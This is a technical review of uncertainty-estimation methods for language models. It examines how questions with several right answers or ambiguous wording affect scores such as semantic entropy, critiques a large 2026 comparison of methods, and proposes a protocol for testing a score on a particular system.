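|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each answer's first token | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The first row averages six open models and the others average five partly different ones, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Within each row, entropy lost some of its value when there were several answers, while agreement lost almost none.

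The instruction to list everything probably explains why agreement held up. A model that can name all three judges will name the same three in every sample, so having several right answers creates no disagreement. It still affects token probabilities, because the model has to name one judge first. On the factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that the highest token probability fell as the number of right answers grew, while the sum of the top five stayed about level, so the model was dividing its probability among more candidates.

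### How often each right answer should appear

Most users want one answer rather than a list, and Tomov and colleagues tested that case. They adapted MAQA and AmbigQA into two datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, which supply an estimated true probability for each right answer. They made the estimates in five steps:

1. A language model rewrites the question to request a single answer, such as one essential component of the fire triangle.
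2. It extracts a keyword, which here could be "fire triangle".
3. Software searches 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those that contain both the keyword and a candidate answer.
4. A second model discards passages that don't state the fact. If the question is who founded Apple, a passage that only calls Steve Jobs its chief executive doesn't count.
5. Each answer's share of the remaining passages becomes its true probability.

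The fire triangle has 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The probabilities are therefore 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, with an entropy of 1.09 nats. The researchers drop any question that has a candidate answer with no passages, which leaves 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*.

They estimate a model's distribution by sampling 30 answers and grouping them into semantic classes. They then compute the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is their definition of epistemic uncertainty. A good score should rank the questions by this divergence. They measure this with concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the larger divergence. As with AUROC, random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

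The experiments used base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table averages the results for the three base models, except for mutual information, which is computed by treating the three as one ensemble. The questions with one right answer come from TriviaQA.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
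| One minus the probability of the likeliest answer | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The scores that worked best on TriviaQA fell furthest. The linear probe lost little on MAQA\*, but it started low and, like the neural network, had been trained on the true divergences of similar questions. AmbigQA\* was easier because many of its questions have one dominant answer. Concordance fell as the entropy of a question's true distribution rose. On the most ambiguous questions, the concordance of several scores dropped below 0.5, meaning that higher scores tended to go with smaller divergences.

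The problem grew worse with model size. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often have not learned any of the correct answers and produce guesses, so their entropy and divergence are both high. When a large model's answers vary, they are more likely to be correct.

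### Whether passage counts are a fair standard

The counts seem stable. Tomov and colleagues repeated the estimates with two much larger collections of web text and other sources and got distributions close to the Wikipedia ones. The concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA\* changed by at most 0.02. When they allowed for sampling error in the counts, the scores did slightly worse.

These checks don't settle whether a model ought to reproduce the counts. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally correct, and nothing about fire requires a model to answer "oxygen" 29% of the time. Nor should doctors decide how often to prescribe a diabetes drug by how often Wikipedia mentions it. The paper argues that the target should come from the training text because an ideal model with unlimited data would match that text. But it acknowledges that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies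 as their data grows. How often an encyclopedia mentions each answer may also differ from how often people give that answer when asked for one example.

The choice of target affects what counts as a failure. A model that always answers "heat" never makes a mistake and has zero entropy, but its divergence is about 1.9 nats because the calculation gives any right answer missing from the samples a probability of 0.01. That is more than half the divergence of a model that always gives the wrong answer "carbon", which is about 3.5 nats.

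That case is common among models trained to follow instructions. Their entropy was close to zero for most questions, even those with several right answers, and their average divergence was well above that of the base models. Tomov and colleagues regard this as undesirable because such a model represents no meaningful range of answers. However, one right answer is enough for a user who wants only one component of the fire triangle.

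When a question has several right answers, the divergence also depends on how the model divides its probability among them, so the drop from TriviaQA to MAQA\* doesn't mean that the scores became that much worse at catching errors.

### Three versions of the same question

Goloburda and colleagues tested correctness directly, using matched questions. They took 592 factual questions from MAQA and had GPT-5 rewrite each in three ways:

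- **One right answer.** The rewritten question contains a clue that only one of the listed answers fits.
- **Several right answers.** The question asks for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- **Ambiguous.** This version removes something essential from the first. In one example, a question names three football competitions and asks which club first won them all. The ambiguous version refers only to "those tournaments".

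Graduate students then checked every question, searching Google to verify the single answers. Ambiguity was the hardest to produce automatically. The students edited 218 of the 592 ambiguous questions and rejected 26. They discarded the whole triplet if any version failed, which left 539 triplets.

Five models answered the questions, and GPT-5 judged the answers. For an ambiguous question, a reply counted as right if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or refused, and wrong if it committed to an answer. The table shows the average PRR of some of the sixteen scores. A PRR of 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. Sequence entropy here is the average negative log probability of several sampled answers.

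| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| CoCoA with mean token entropy | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
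| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| NumSet | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

Every score did worse in the other three settings, and the two best in the first column dropped the most when several answers were correct. Sequence entropy came first in the full mix, but its lead of 0.001 over semantic entropy is too small to matter. The scores still worked far better than random rejection, so these results support a milder conclusion than the near-chance results on MAQA\*.

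The averages also hide large differences between the models. This table compares the first two settings for semantic entropy.

| Model | Accuracy: one right answer | Accuracy: several | PRR: one right answer | PRR: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.611 | 0.640 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.605 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.533 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.743 | 0.237 |
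| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.454 | 0.252 |

The two strongest models account for almost 90% of the average fall. For Qwen, seven of the sixteen scores improved. GPT-4.1's figures are imprecise because it made only 28 mistakes on the first set and 44 on the second, but Llama 3.3's drop is too large to dismiss as imprecision.

Those two models are also the only ones whose accuracy fell. This is odd, because naming any valid answer should usually be easier than naming a particular one. Incomplete answer lists could explain both results. The students checked that each rewritten question fitted its list, but their instructions didn't tell them to look for valid answers missing from it. If a strong model confidently gives a right answer that isn't on the list, the judge marks it wrong and the score appears to have missed an error. Rechecking GPT-4.1's 44 supposed mistakes by hand could test this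 explanation.

### Why the two sources mislead scores in opposite ways

Several right answers should raise a model's uncertainty scores even when it knows them all. If a question has *N* equally good answers, the model may give each a probability of 1/*N*, so the negative log probability of whichever answer it gives is log *N*. With eight answers, this is 2.08 nats. Repeated samples will also name different answers, which raises uncertainty scores based on agreement between samples.

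This doesn't change the ranking if every question has the same number of answers, because each score rises equally, but it can when the numbers differ. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer to another question with probability 0.3, for a score of 1.20. A system that withholds the more uncertain of the two answers will withhold the right one, which scores 2.08, and release the wrong one.

The increase is log *N* for a model that spreads its probability evenly, but models trained to follow instructions often don't. Tomov's group found near-zero entropies, which imply a much smaller increase for many questions. Goloburda and colleagues tested only models trained this way, and their plots for Gemma 3 12B still show the uncertainty of correct answers shifting upwards when several answers were valid.

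An ambiguous question can instead produce much the same answer every time, because the model settles on one reading. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in AmbigQA, where several answers usually mean several readings. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of entropy was 0.79 on questions with one answer and 0.76 on questions with several, a smaller fall than the one from 0.81 to 0.70 on their own factual questions. They attribute the smaller fall to the model choosing a reading and then treating the question as if it had one answer.

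Goloburda and colleagues conclude that ambiguity "deflates" uncertainty. They compared answers to ambiguous questions with wrong answers to clear ones, and the wrong answers had higher uncertainty. This difference is a problem for an operator who wants to catch both kinds of answer, but it doesn't mean that making a clear question ambiguous lowers the model's uncertainty.

### What the ambiguous questions measure

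The five models gave 2,695 replies to ambiguous questions, and the judge counted only 23 as requests for clarification. Nineteen of those came from Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt discouraged such requests with its instructions to answer in one sentence and to "Provide only the answer", so the count is weak evidence of how often the same models would ask for clarification in an ordinary conversation.

As a result, nearly every ambiguous question counts as a mistake, whatever the model answered. In the setting that mixes clear and ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 has 567 replies marked wrong, 539 of them because the question was ambiguous. A score that perfectly recognised ambiguous questions but ranked the answers to clear ones at random would have a PRR of about 0.94. A score that caught every factual error but treated ambiguous questions like correctly answered ones would get about 0.04. The best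 real score got 0.425 for this model.

This setting therefore mainly tests whether a score can detect missing information. That is useful, but a simpler tool might do it better. Many of the rewritten questions use phrases such as "that building" without saying what they refer to, and a program could look for these without using the model's probabilities. Ambiguity in real questions is often harder to see. For example, someone who asks about *The Jungle Book* may not know that there is more than one film.

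The same arithmetic clarifies the claim about deflation. Semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.389 for GPT-4.1 in this setting, which would be unlikely unless ambiguous questions generally had higher entropy than clear questions the model answered correctly. Ambiguity therefore appears to have raised this model's uncertainty, but not enough to make the two kinds of question easy to separate.

None of the five models was a reasoning model, and Goloburda and colleagues leave such models to future work. Reasoning might reveal that a question lacks a date, or it might commit the model early to one reading that the rest of the trace then justifies. Until someone tests reasoning models, the results apply only to models that answer directly.

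### Scoring what the system does

An operator can't use an uncertainty score to decide whether to ask the user, abstain or look something up if the score is the same in all three situations. Several papers from 2026 therefore score the response itself. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions, including how often the model wrongly says "I don't know" to an answerable question and how often it refuses an unanswerable one and correctly explains what is missing. A model that refused every question would have a perfect refusal rate on the unanswerable ones, but it would also wrongly refuse every answerable one.

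*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is a chosen threshold. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward for answering is *p* − τ, so the model should answer only when *p* is above τ.

The rule has no reward for asking, but one could be added, as in this constructed example. Suppose τ is 0.6 and a question has two equally likely readings. A model that knows the answer to both but answers at once will match the user's meaning half the time, for an average score of −0.1. If asking lowers the score by 0.1 for the inconvenience but raises the chance of being right to 0.95, the average becomes 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. A model that knows neither answer will have to abstain even after the user replies, so asking only lowers its score by 0.1. Whether to ask therefore depends on what the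 model knows as well as on whether the question is ambiguous.

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) found this dependence in simulated conversations based on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous. When a model asked for clarification, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user and replied according to a hidden intention. In the main method, the model samples ten answers, reads them in a second prompt, and decides whether to answer, ask or abstain. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right for the user's intended reading, excluding questions on which the model abstained. The last column covers three versions of the prompt.

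| Model | Answers at once | Gets the clarified question from the start | Chooses a response without samples | Chooses after reading its samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 40.8 to 60.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 42.8 | 58.8 to 63.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.4 to 69.8 |

Perfectly clarifying the question raised Gemini's score by almost ten points but Qwen3 8B's by less than one, because the smaller model often couldn't answer either reading correctly. Most of Qwen's improvement in the last column came from abstaining. The percentages are hard to compare because a model can raise its accuracy by declining more questions. The range for Qwen3 8B also shows how much its results depend on the wording of the prompt.

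All six models rarely asked or abstained by default, which suggests that the restrictive prompt wasn't the only reason for the low rate in the triplet test. Even when they could see their samples, the models had difficulty telling when to ask from when to abstain. The researchers turned off the reasoning modes because of their cost and left the option of looking something up to future work.

*CLAIM* (2026) bases the same decision on two signals, the entropy of the model's answers and a reasoning model's assessment of whether the question lacks essential information. If the two disagree, a third model decides. The second signal is needed because some answerable questions get varied answers, and some questions with missing information get consistent ones.

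Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, make the model's knowledge part of the definition of ambiguity. In their example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that knows only the later film has access to just one of them. Their method, CircleClar, estimates how many answers a model has access to. The model lists every answer it finds plausible and writes a more specific question for each, such as one that names the 1967 film. It then answers each new question several times, and the method keeps the original answer if the model reliably gives it again.

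An operator could have the model ask the user when two or more answers survive, reply when one does, and abstain when none does. Tang and colleagues report that the number of surviving answers is an effective basis for this choice, and that CircleClar recovered the set of known answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. A false answer can also survive the check if the model gives it consistently. And if the model has learned about only the 2016 film, it will reply without asking which film the user meant, so a user who meant the 1967 film will get a confident answer about the wrong one.

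These papers also differ on what counts as a good response. Suppose a model replies that the answer depends on the film, but that Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in 1967. Many users would find this helpful. Goloburda's judge would mark it as wrong because the model committed to an answer, while the judge in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) could count it as a proper abstention because the reply acknowledges the ambiguity.

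## What large comparisons of methods have found

Most of the tests described so far compare a few scores on one kind of question, but a developer choosing among dozens of scores needs to see them tried on the same models and tasks. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on five models and three datasets. Their tables show that Deg and EigV, which both measure agreement between sampled answers, are good choices for short factual questions, but that other scores often beat them on other tasks and the best choice also depends on the model. These results are too mixed to support the paper's conclusion that Deg and EigV consistently outperform the others.

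### How the 2026 comparison worked

The open models were Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, all small enough for the researchers' single graphics card. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, through its developer's online service. They treated it as a closed model and applied only seven methods to it, all of which work from text alone.

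The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Each open model answered directly in one set of runs and wrote a reasoning trace before answering in another. The study applied 16 methods to the direct answers. For the reasoning runs, it added Topo-UQ, which measures how stable the model's explanations are, and four variants of CoT-UQ, which checks whether the reasoning steps fit the final answer.

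They then ranked the methods by their average performance on seven metrics across the four open models. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't count towards this ranking.

### Whether Deg and EigV are the best scores

Deg and EigV rank highest overall, both with and without reasoning. By AUROC alone, one of the two came first in 8 of the 24 combinations of open model, dataset and setting. BSDetector came first in 6, although Ou and colleagues place it only in the third tier for direct answers.

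The results for Qwen3 1.7B on TriviaQA, without reasoning, show how averaging over metrics can change which method wins. Deg ranked sixth by AUROC with 0.699, behind methods including BSDetector (0.723) and MARS (0.717). By expected calibration error (ECE), however, Deg and EigV tied for second. Their ECE was 0.50, meaning that their confidences differed from the observed accuracy by 50 percentage points on average. Those confidences are too inaccurate to use as probabilities, but the two methods ranked high because most others did even worse. Ecc ranked first by ECE, although its AUROC was 0.37, well below chance.

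The next table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA for direct answers and for answers with reasoning.

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B, direct | Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning | Qwen3 4B, direct | Qwen3 4B, reasoning | Llama 3.2 3B, direct | Llama 3.2 3B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| BSDetector | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
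| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With reasoning, Deg was the best score on TriviaQA, or within 0.003 of the best, for all four open models. For direct answers from Qwen3 4B, P(True) and sequence probability were clearly better than Deg. P(True) was no better than chance for Llama 3.2 3B, so a method chosen from the Qwen results could be useless on Llama.

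BSDetector, which combines agreement with the model's judgement of its own answer, did best on GSM8K with reasoning. It came first for every open model.

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSDetector | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Deg | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
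| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Self-judgement probably doesn't explain BSDetector's lead with Llama 3.2 3B, since P(True) also relies on self-judgement and reached only 0.43 there. BSDetector may compare long worked solutions better than the other methods do, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

On HumanEval, Deg's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.61 for the four open models. Deg usually compares answers with an inference model trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, and there is little reason to expect such a model to detect whether two programs do the same thing. P(True) reached 0.70 with direct answers from Qwen3 1.7B, and BSDetector reached 0.76 with direct answers from Qwen3 4B. Most other differences on HumanEval are too small to interpret.

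### Results that may come from faults in the test

Some of the low scores probably reflect the experiment more than the methods. When Qwen3 1.7B answered GSM8K problems directly, 14 of the 16 methods had an AUROC below 0.5. The model got so few answers right that a few lucky guesses could change the order of the methods. Ou and colleagues take the low AUPRC and AUARC on direct GSM8K answers as evidence that uncertainty is harder to quantify in mathematics. But both metrics fall automatically when a model gets fewer answers right, so the low values can't support that inference.

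Ecc is a different case, because its low scores on TriviaQA are too consistent to be noise. For the four open models, its AUROC was between 0.26 and 0.37 for direct answers and between 0.19 and 0.22 with reasoning. An AUROC of 0.19 means the score separates right from wrong answers quite well but ranks them in reverse, and flipping the score's sign would raise the AUROC to 0.81. Lin and Trivedi designed Ecc so that a larger value means more uncertainty, but the software may have mistakenly treated it as a confidence score. If so, Ecc's place near the bottom of the ranking does not reflect the method's quality.

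Topo-UQ also had AUROCs of 0.30 and 0.35 on TriviaQA with the two Llama models. A simple reversal is less likely here, because Topo-UQ's AUROC was 0.62 on GSM8K with Qwen3 4B. Still, results this far below chance need an explanation before anyone concludes, as Ou and colleagues do, that methods designed for reasoning rank lowest.

The published figures also suggest that the methods scored different sets of answers. On Qwen3 4B's direct answers to GSM8K problems, Deg had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, so its AUARC of 0.045 should be close to the model's accuracy. If the accuracy is *a*, even a perfect ranking has an AUARC of only *a*(1 − log *a*) on a large test set, which is 0.18 for an accuracy of 4.5%. But verbalised confidence had an AUARC of 0.31, and P(True) had 0.38, which requires an accuracy of at least 12%.

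The prompts for these two methods may have given the model room to work through the problem before answering. Any resulting gain in accuracy would help users, but it would also improve AUPRC, AUARC and AURC, three of the seven metrics, even if uncertainty scoring were no better. This possibility also weakens the paper's conclusion that self-evaluation methods are more credible because their AUROC, AUPRC and AUARC vary less between datasets. If these methods scored easier sets of answers on GSM8K, their AUPRC and AUARC would vary less for that reason alone.

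The HumanEval results for DeepSeek-V3 look doubtful too. The AUPRCs and AUARCs imply that it solved only about a third of the problems, while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B solved more than half. A fault in extracting or running DeepSeek's code would explain this better than a lack of programming ability, and would cause many correct answers to be marked wrong. Six of the seven methods had an AUROC below 0.5 in this test.

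### What reasoning changes

Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved the three ranking metrics by an average of 33% on GSM8K and 4.5% on TriviaQA, but worsened them by about 2% on HumanEval. Much of the gain on GSM8K comes from higher accuracy, which raises AUPRC and AUARC even for an uninformative score, as it did for MaxTokProb with Qwen3 1.7B.

AUROC gives a fairer comparison, and by that measure reasoning helped some methods and hurt others. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 4B, reasoning raised the AUROC of Deg from 0.76 to 0.88 but lowered that of sequence probability from 0.85 to 0.65 and that of P(True) from 0.86 to 0.70. Deg's AUROC hardly changed for the Llama models. Ou and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 writes more coherent traces, so there is more to compare when scoring agreement.

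Even these comparisons need some caution. The margins of error on TriviaQA are roughly twice as wide with reasoning, which suggests that those runs used far fewer questions. If the questions were different, that may explain part of the change in AUROC.

Sequence probability fell from second to twelfth in the overall ranking of 16 methods. Its AUROC got worse in some tests, but calibration also contributed to the fall. A trace of hundreds of tokens has a probability close to zero even when the answer is right. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B got about 83% of its answers right with reasoning, and sequence probability had an ECE of 0.82. Fitting the confidences to labelled answers would remove most of that error but wouldn't restore the lost AUROC.

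### Whether larger models have better uncertainty

Ou and colleagues also claim an "empirical scaling law" in which larger models are more accurate and have lower average uncertainty. They plotted average uncertainty against accuracy for semantic entropy, EigV, NumSet and BSDetector. But they tested only two sizes from each model family, and any two points lie on a straight line, so the plots can show only the direction of a trend. Fitting a power law like those for training loss would take many sizes over a much wider range.

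The researchers also conclude that larger models tend to be better calibrated, but this doesn't follow from lower uncertainty. Suppose a small model is right 50% of the time with an average confidence of 60%, while a larger one is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 90%. The larger model is more accurate and less uncertain, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points instead of 10.

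Their own calibration results are mixed. On TriviaQA without reasoning, the ECE of semantic entropy fell from 0.45 with Llama 3.2 1B to 0.31 with the 3B model. On GSM8K without reasoning, it rose from 0.57 to 0.59, and the ECE of the other three scores also rose by 0.02 to 0.03. With reasoning, increasing Llama's size improved the calibration of NumSet and BSDetector on GSM8K but worsened that of semantic entropy and EigV.

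Low uncertainty can also make errors harder to find, as Tan's group showed with errors that a model repeats in every sample. A fall in average entropy after a model upgrade is therefore not evidence that the remaining answers are safer.

### Why other comparisons can have different winners

Which method ranks first in a comparison depends on the methods and tasks included, and four broad comparisons differ considerably in both.

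Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, covered eleven datasets and implemented nearly thirty methods in shared software. Besides question answering, they tested the methods on translation, summarisation, and the checking of individual claims in English, Mandarin, Arabic and Russian. Xia and colleagues excluded methods that need extra data or changes to the model, so their ranking leaves out trained probes and adapter ensembles. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) is about what happens to the scores in conditions closer to actual use.

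| Comparison | Tasks | Methods admitted | Distinctive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | Trivia, mathematics, code | 21 with open or reproducible code | Answers with and without reasoning |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Question answering, translation, summarisation, single claims | Nearly thirty, some of which need training data | Converting scores into usable confidences |
| Xia and colleagues | Datasets from several domains | Only those that need no extra data or model changes | Ranking and rejection on the same answers |
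| *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* | Short and long answers | Includes short-answer scores adapted to long text | Thresholds, altered inputs and combined scores |

Claim checking rules out some methods before any scores are compared. Suppose a model writes a biography with twenty claims and an operator wants to know which ones to verify. Vashurin and colleagues note that methods based on repeated sampling don't work at this level, because another sample may not mention the same claims. This excludes Deg and EigV in their original form, however well they do on trivia. Token-based scores still apply, because they can be computed from only the tokens that express each claim. Claim-Conditioned Probability, which was designed for this task, replaces individual tokens with the model's alternatives and checks whether the claim still means the same.

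Vashurin and colleagues also say that scores based on token probabilities often perform about as well as methods that need much more computation. This fits the strong result for sequence probability with Qwen3 4B but not its weak results with the Llama models.

Papers also categorize the same methods differently. Ou and colleagues call Deg and EigV "consensus-based", Vashurin and colleagues put them under sample diversity, and Xia and colleagues put them under semantic clustering. Ratings of computation differ too. Vashurin and colleagues rate the computation for semantic entropy as high because it needs several answers, while Ou and colleagues rate it as medium because they reserve "high" for methods that involve training. A claim that one family performs best with medium computation is hard to compare with other papers unless the paper names the methods and the number of samples.

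Researchers also differ over which answer to grade. According to Xia and colleagues, some grade the majority answer among the samples, while others grade an extra answer generated at a low temperature. Suppose the correct answer is Edinburgh, six of ten samples say Edinburgh, and the extra answer is Glasgow. The entropy of the samples is the same either way, but the graded answer is right under the first convention and wrong under the second.

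### From a good ranking to a working threshold

The results above concern how well a score ranks answers. To act on a score, an operator usually chooses a threshold and flags answers above it, as Kang and colleagues describe. That threshold can fail on new questions even if the score still ranks the answers perfectly.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tests the choice of threshold, because a threshold that works on one kind of question can fail on another. It criticises earlier benchmarks, including LM-Polygraph, for leaving this out. Suppose a developer tests a score on trivia, where right answers have an entropy of about 0.3 and wrong ones about 0.9, and has the system withhold any answer above 0.6. On legal questions, right answers have an entropy of about 0.8 and wrong ones about 1.4, perhaps because there are more ways to phrase them. The AUROC is 1 on both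 sets, but the system withholds every legal answer. The paper's experiments with altered inputs also found inconsistent performance, similar to that in an earlier study that paraphrased questions or translated them into other languages.

Vashurin and colleagues also address the problem that users can't interpret a raw score. They tried rescaling scores to the range from 0 to 1 and proposed confidences fitted to measured quality. In the simplest version, they divide a set of labelled answers into bins by uncertainty and use the average quality in each bin as the confidence. If 72 of 100 labelled answers with an entropy between 0.5 and 0.7 are right, a new answer in that range gets a confidence of 0.72. All answers in a bin get the same confidence, so the ranking within the bin is lost. The confidence also becomes less reliable as the new questions differ more from the labelled ones. In the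 legal example, answers with an entropy of 0.8 would get the low confidence that fits trivia answers with the same entropy.

### How far results from small models carry over

The 2026 comparison covers only models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, apart from DeepSeek-V3, which was released in 2024. Results from the small models are a weak guide to today's leading systems, but the DeepSeek-V3 results give some idea of how the findings might differ for those systems.

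On TriviaQA, Deg's AUROC was 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.84 for Llama 3.2 3B. Ou and colleagues suggest that closed models may separate right from wrong answers better, because DeepSeek's average performance over all metrics was higher on this dataset. The AUROCs contradict this. DeepSeek answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, which raises its AUARC.

The low AUROC probably arose because DeepSeek's samples nearly always agreed. If a method gives every answer a confidence of 1 and a fifth of the answers are wrong, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.20. Deg's were close to that, at 0.19 and 0.21 respectively. If we treat each question as one on which the samples either agreed or disagreed, an AUROC of 0.57 means that disagreement was only about 15 percentage points more common among wrong answers than among right ones, which is hardly enough for an operator to build a useful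 filter.

BSDetector's results held up better. Its AUROC was 0.81 for DeepSeek's direct answers on GSM8K, where Deg had 0.68, and it also came first on TriviaQA, though with only 0.58. Self-judgement may also improve with model size. Vashurin and colleagues cite the Anthropic paper that introduced P(True) as finding that the method beats sequence probability on models with at least 70 billion parameters. A comparison limited to small models could therefore rank P(True) too low. Ou and colleagues didn't test P(True) on DeepSeek-V3.

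The benchmarks are also less useful for strong models. Suppose a model solves 98% of 1,300 mathematics problems, which leaves 26 errors. An AUROC of 0.75 then has a 95% interval of about ±0.11 by the approximation used earlier. With 164 programming problems and 8 errors, the interval is about ±0.20. Most of the differences between methods in these tables would fall within intervals this wide, so comparing methods on a strong model requires harder questions or many more of them.

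A calibration figure in a developer's documentation would be better evidence about a current model than an extrapolation from Llama 3.2 1B, but it would apply only to the prompts, settings and questions that the developer used. An operator who adds a search tool or changes the system message has to measure calibration again.

### A test protocol

The following procedure would avoid the faults described above. It assumes that a developer wants to choose a score for one particular system.

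1. Write down the decision that the score will support and choose one main metric for it before seeing any results. Report the other metrics separately instead of averaging ranks.
2. Fix the model version, prompt, decoding settings, number of samples, and any reasoning or retrieval. Generate one answer per question and have every method score that same answer. If a method needs a prompt that changes the answer, treat it as a separate system and report its accuracy.
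3. Collect questions from the intended use, including some that are ambiguous or have several right answers, and report these groups separately. Aim for at least 100 right and 100 wrong answers. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that takes about 2,000 questions.
4. Label the answers with an exact check where one exists. Otherwise, label a sample by hand and see whether the automatic labels change the order of the methods. Investigate any case where a strong model seems to do worse than a weak one.
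5. Set aside some labelled questions for choosing the threshold and fitting the conversion to probabilities. Use them also to confirm that higher scores mean more uncertainty. An AUROC far below 0.5 calls for a check of the sign, the labels and the software before anyone blames the method.
6. Include answer length, sequence probability (if the model supplies token probabilities) and the model's stated confidence as baselines. Resample the questions to get an interval for the difference between each method and the best baseline.
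7. Apply the chosen threshold, unchanged, to reworded questions and to a subject that was missing from the set used to choose it. Report how many answers the system withholds and how many of the released ones are wrong.
8. Measure the extra computation and delay per question. For direct answers to TriviaQA questions from Qwen3 4B, sequence probability needed one answer and had an AUROC of 0.85, while Deg needed several and had 0.76. With reasoning the order reversed, so repeat the test whenever the model or its settings change.
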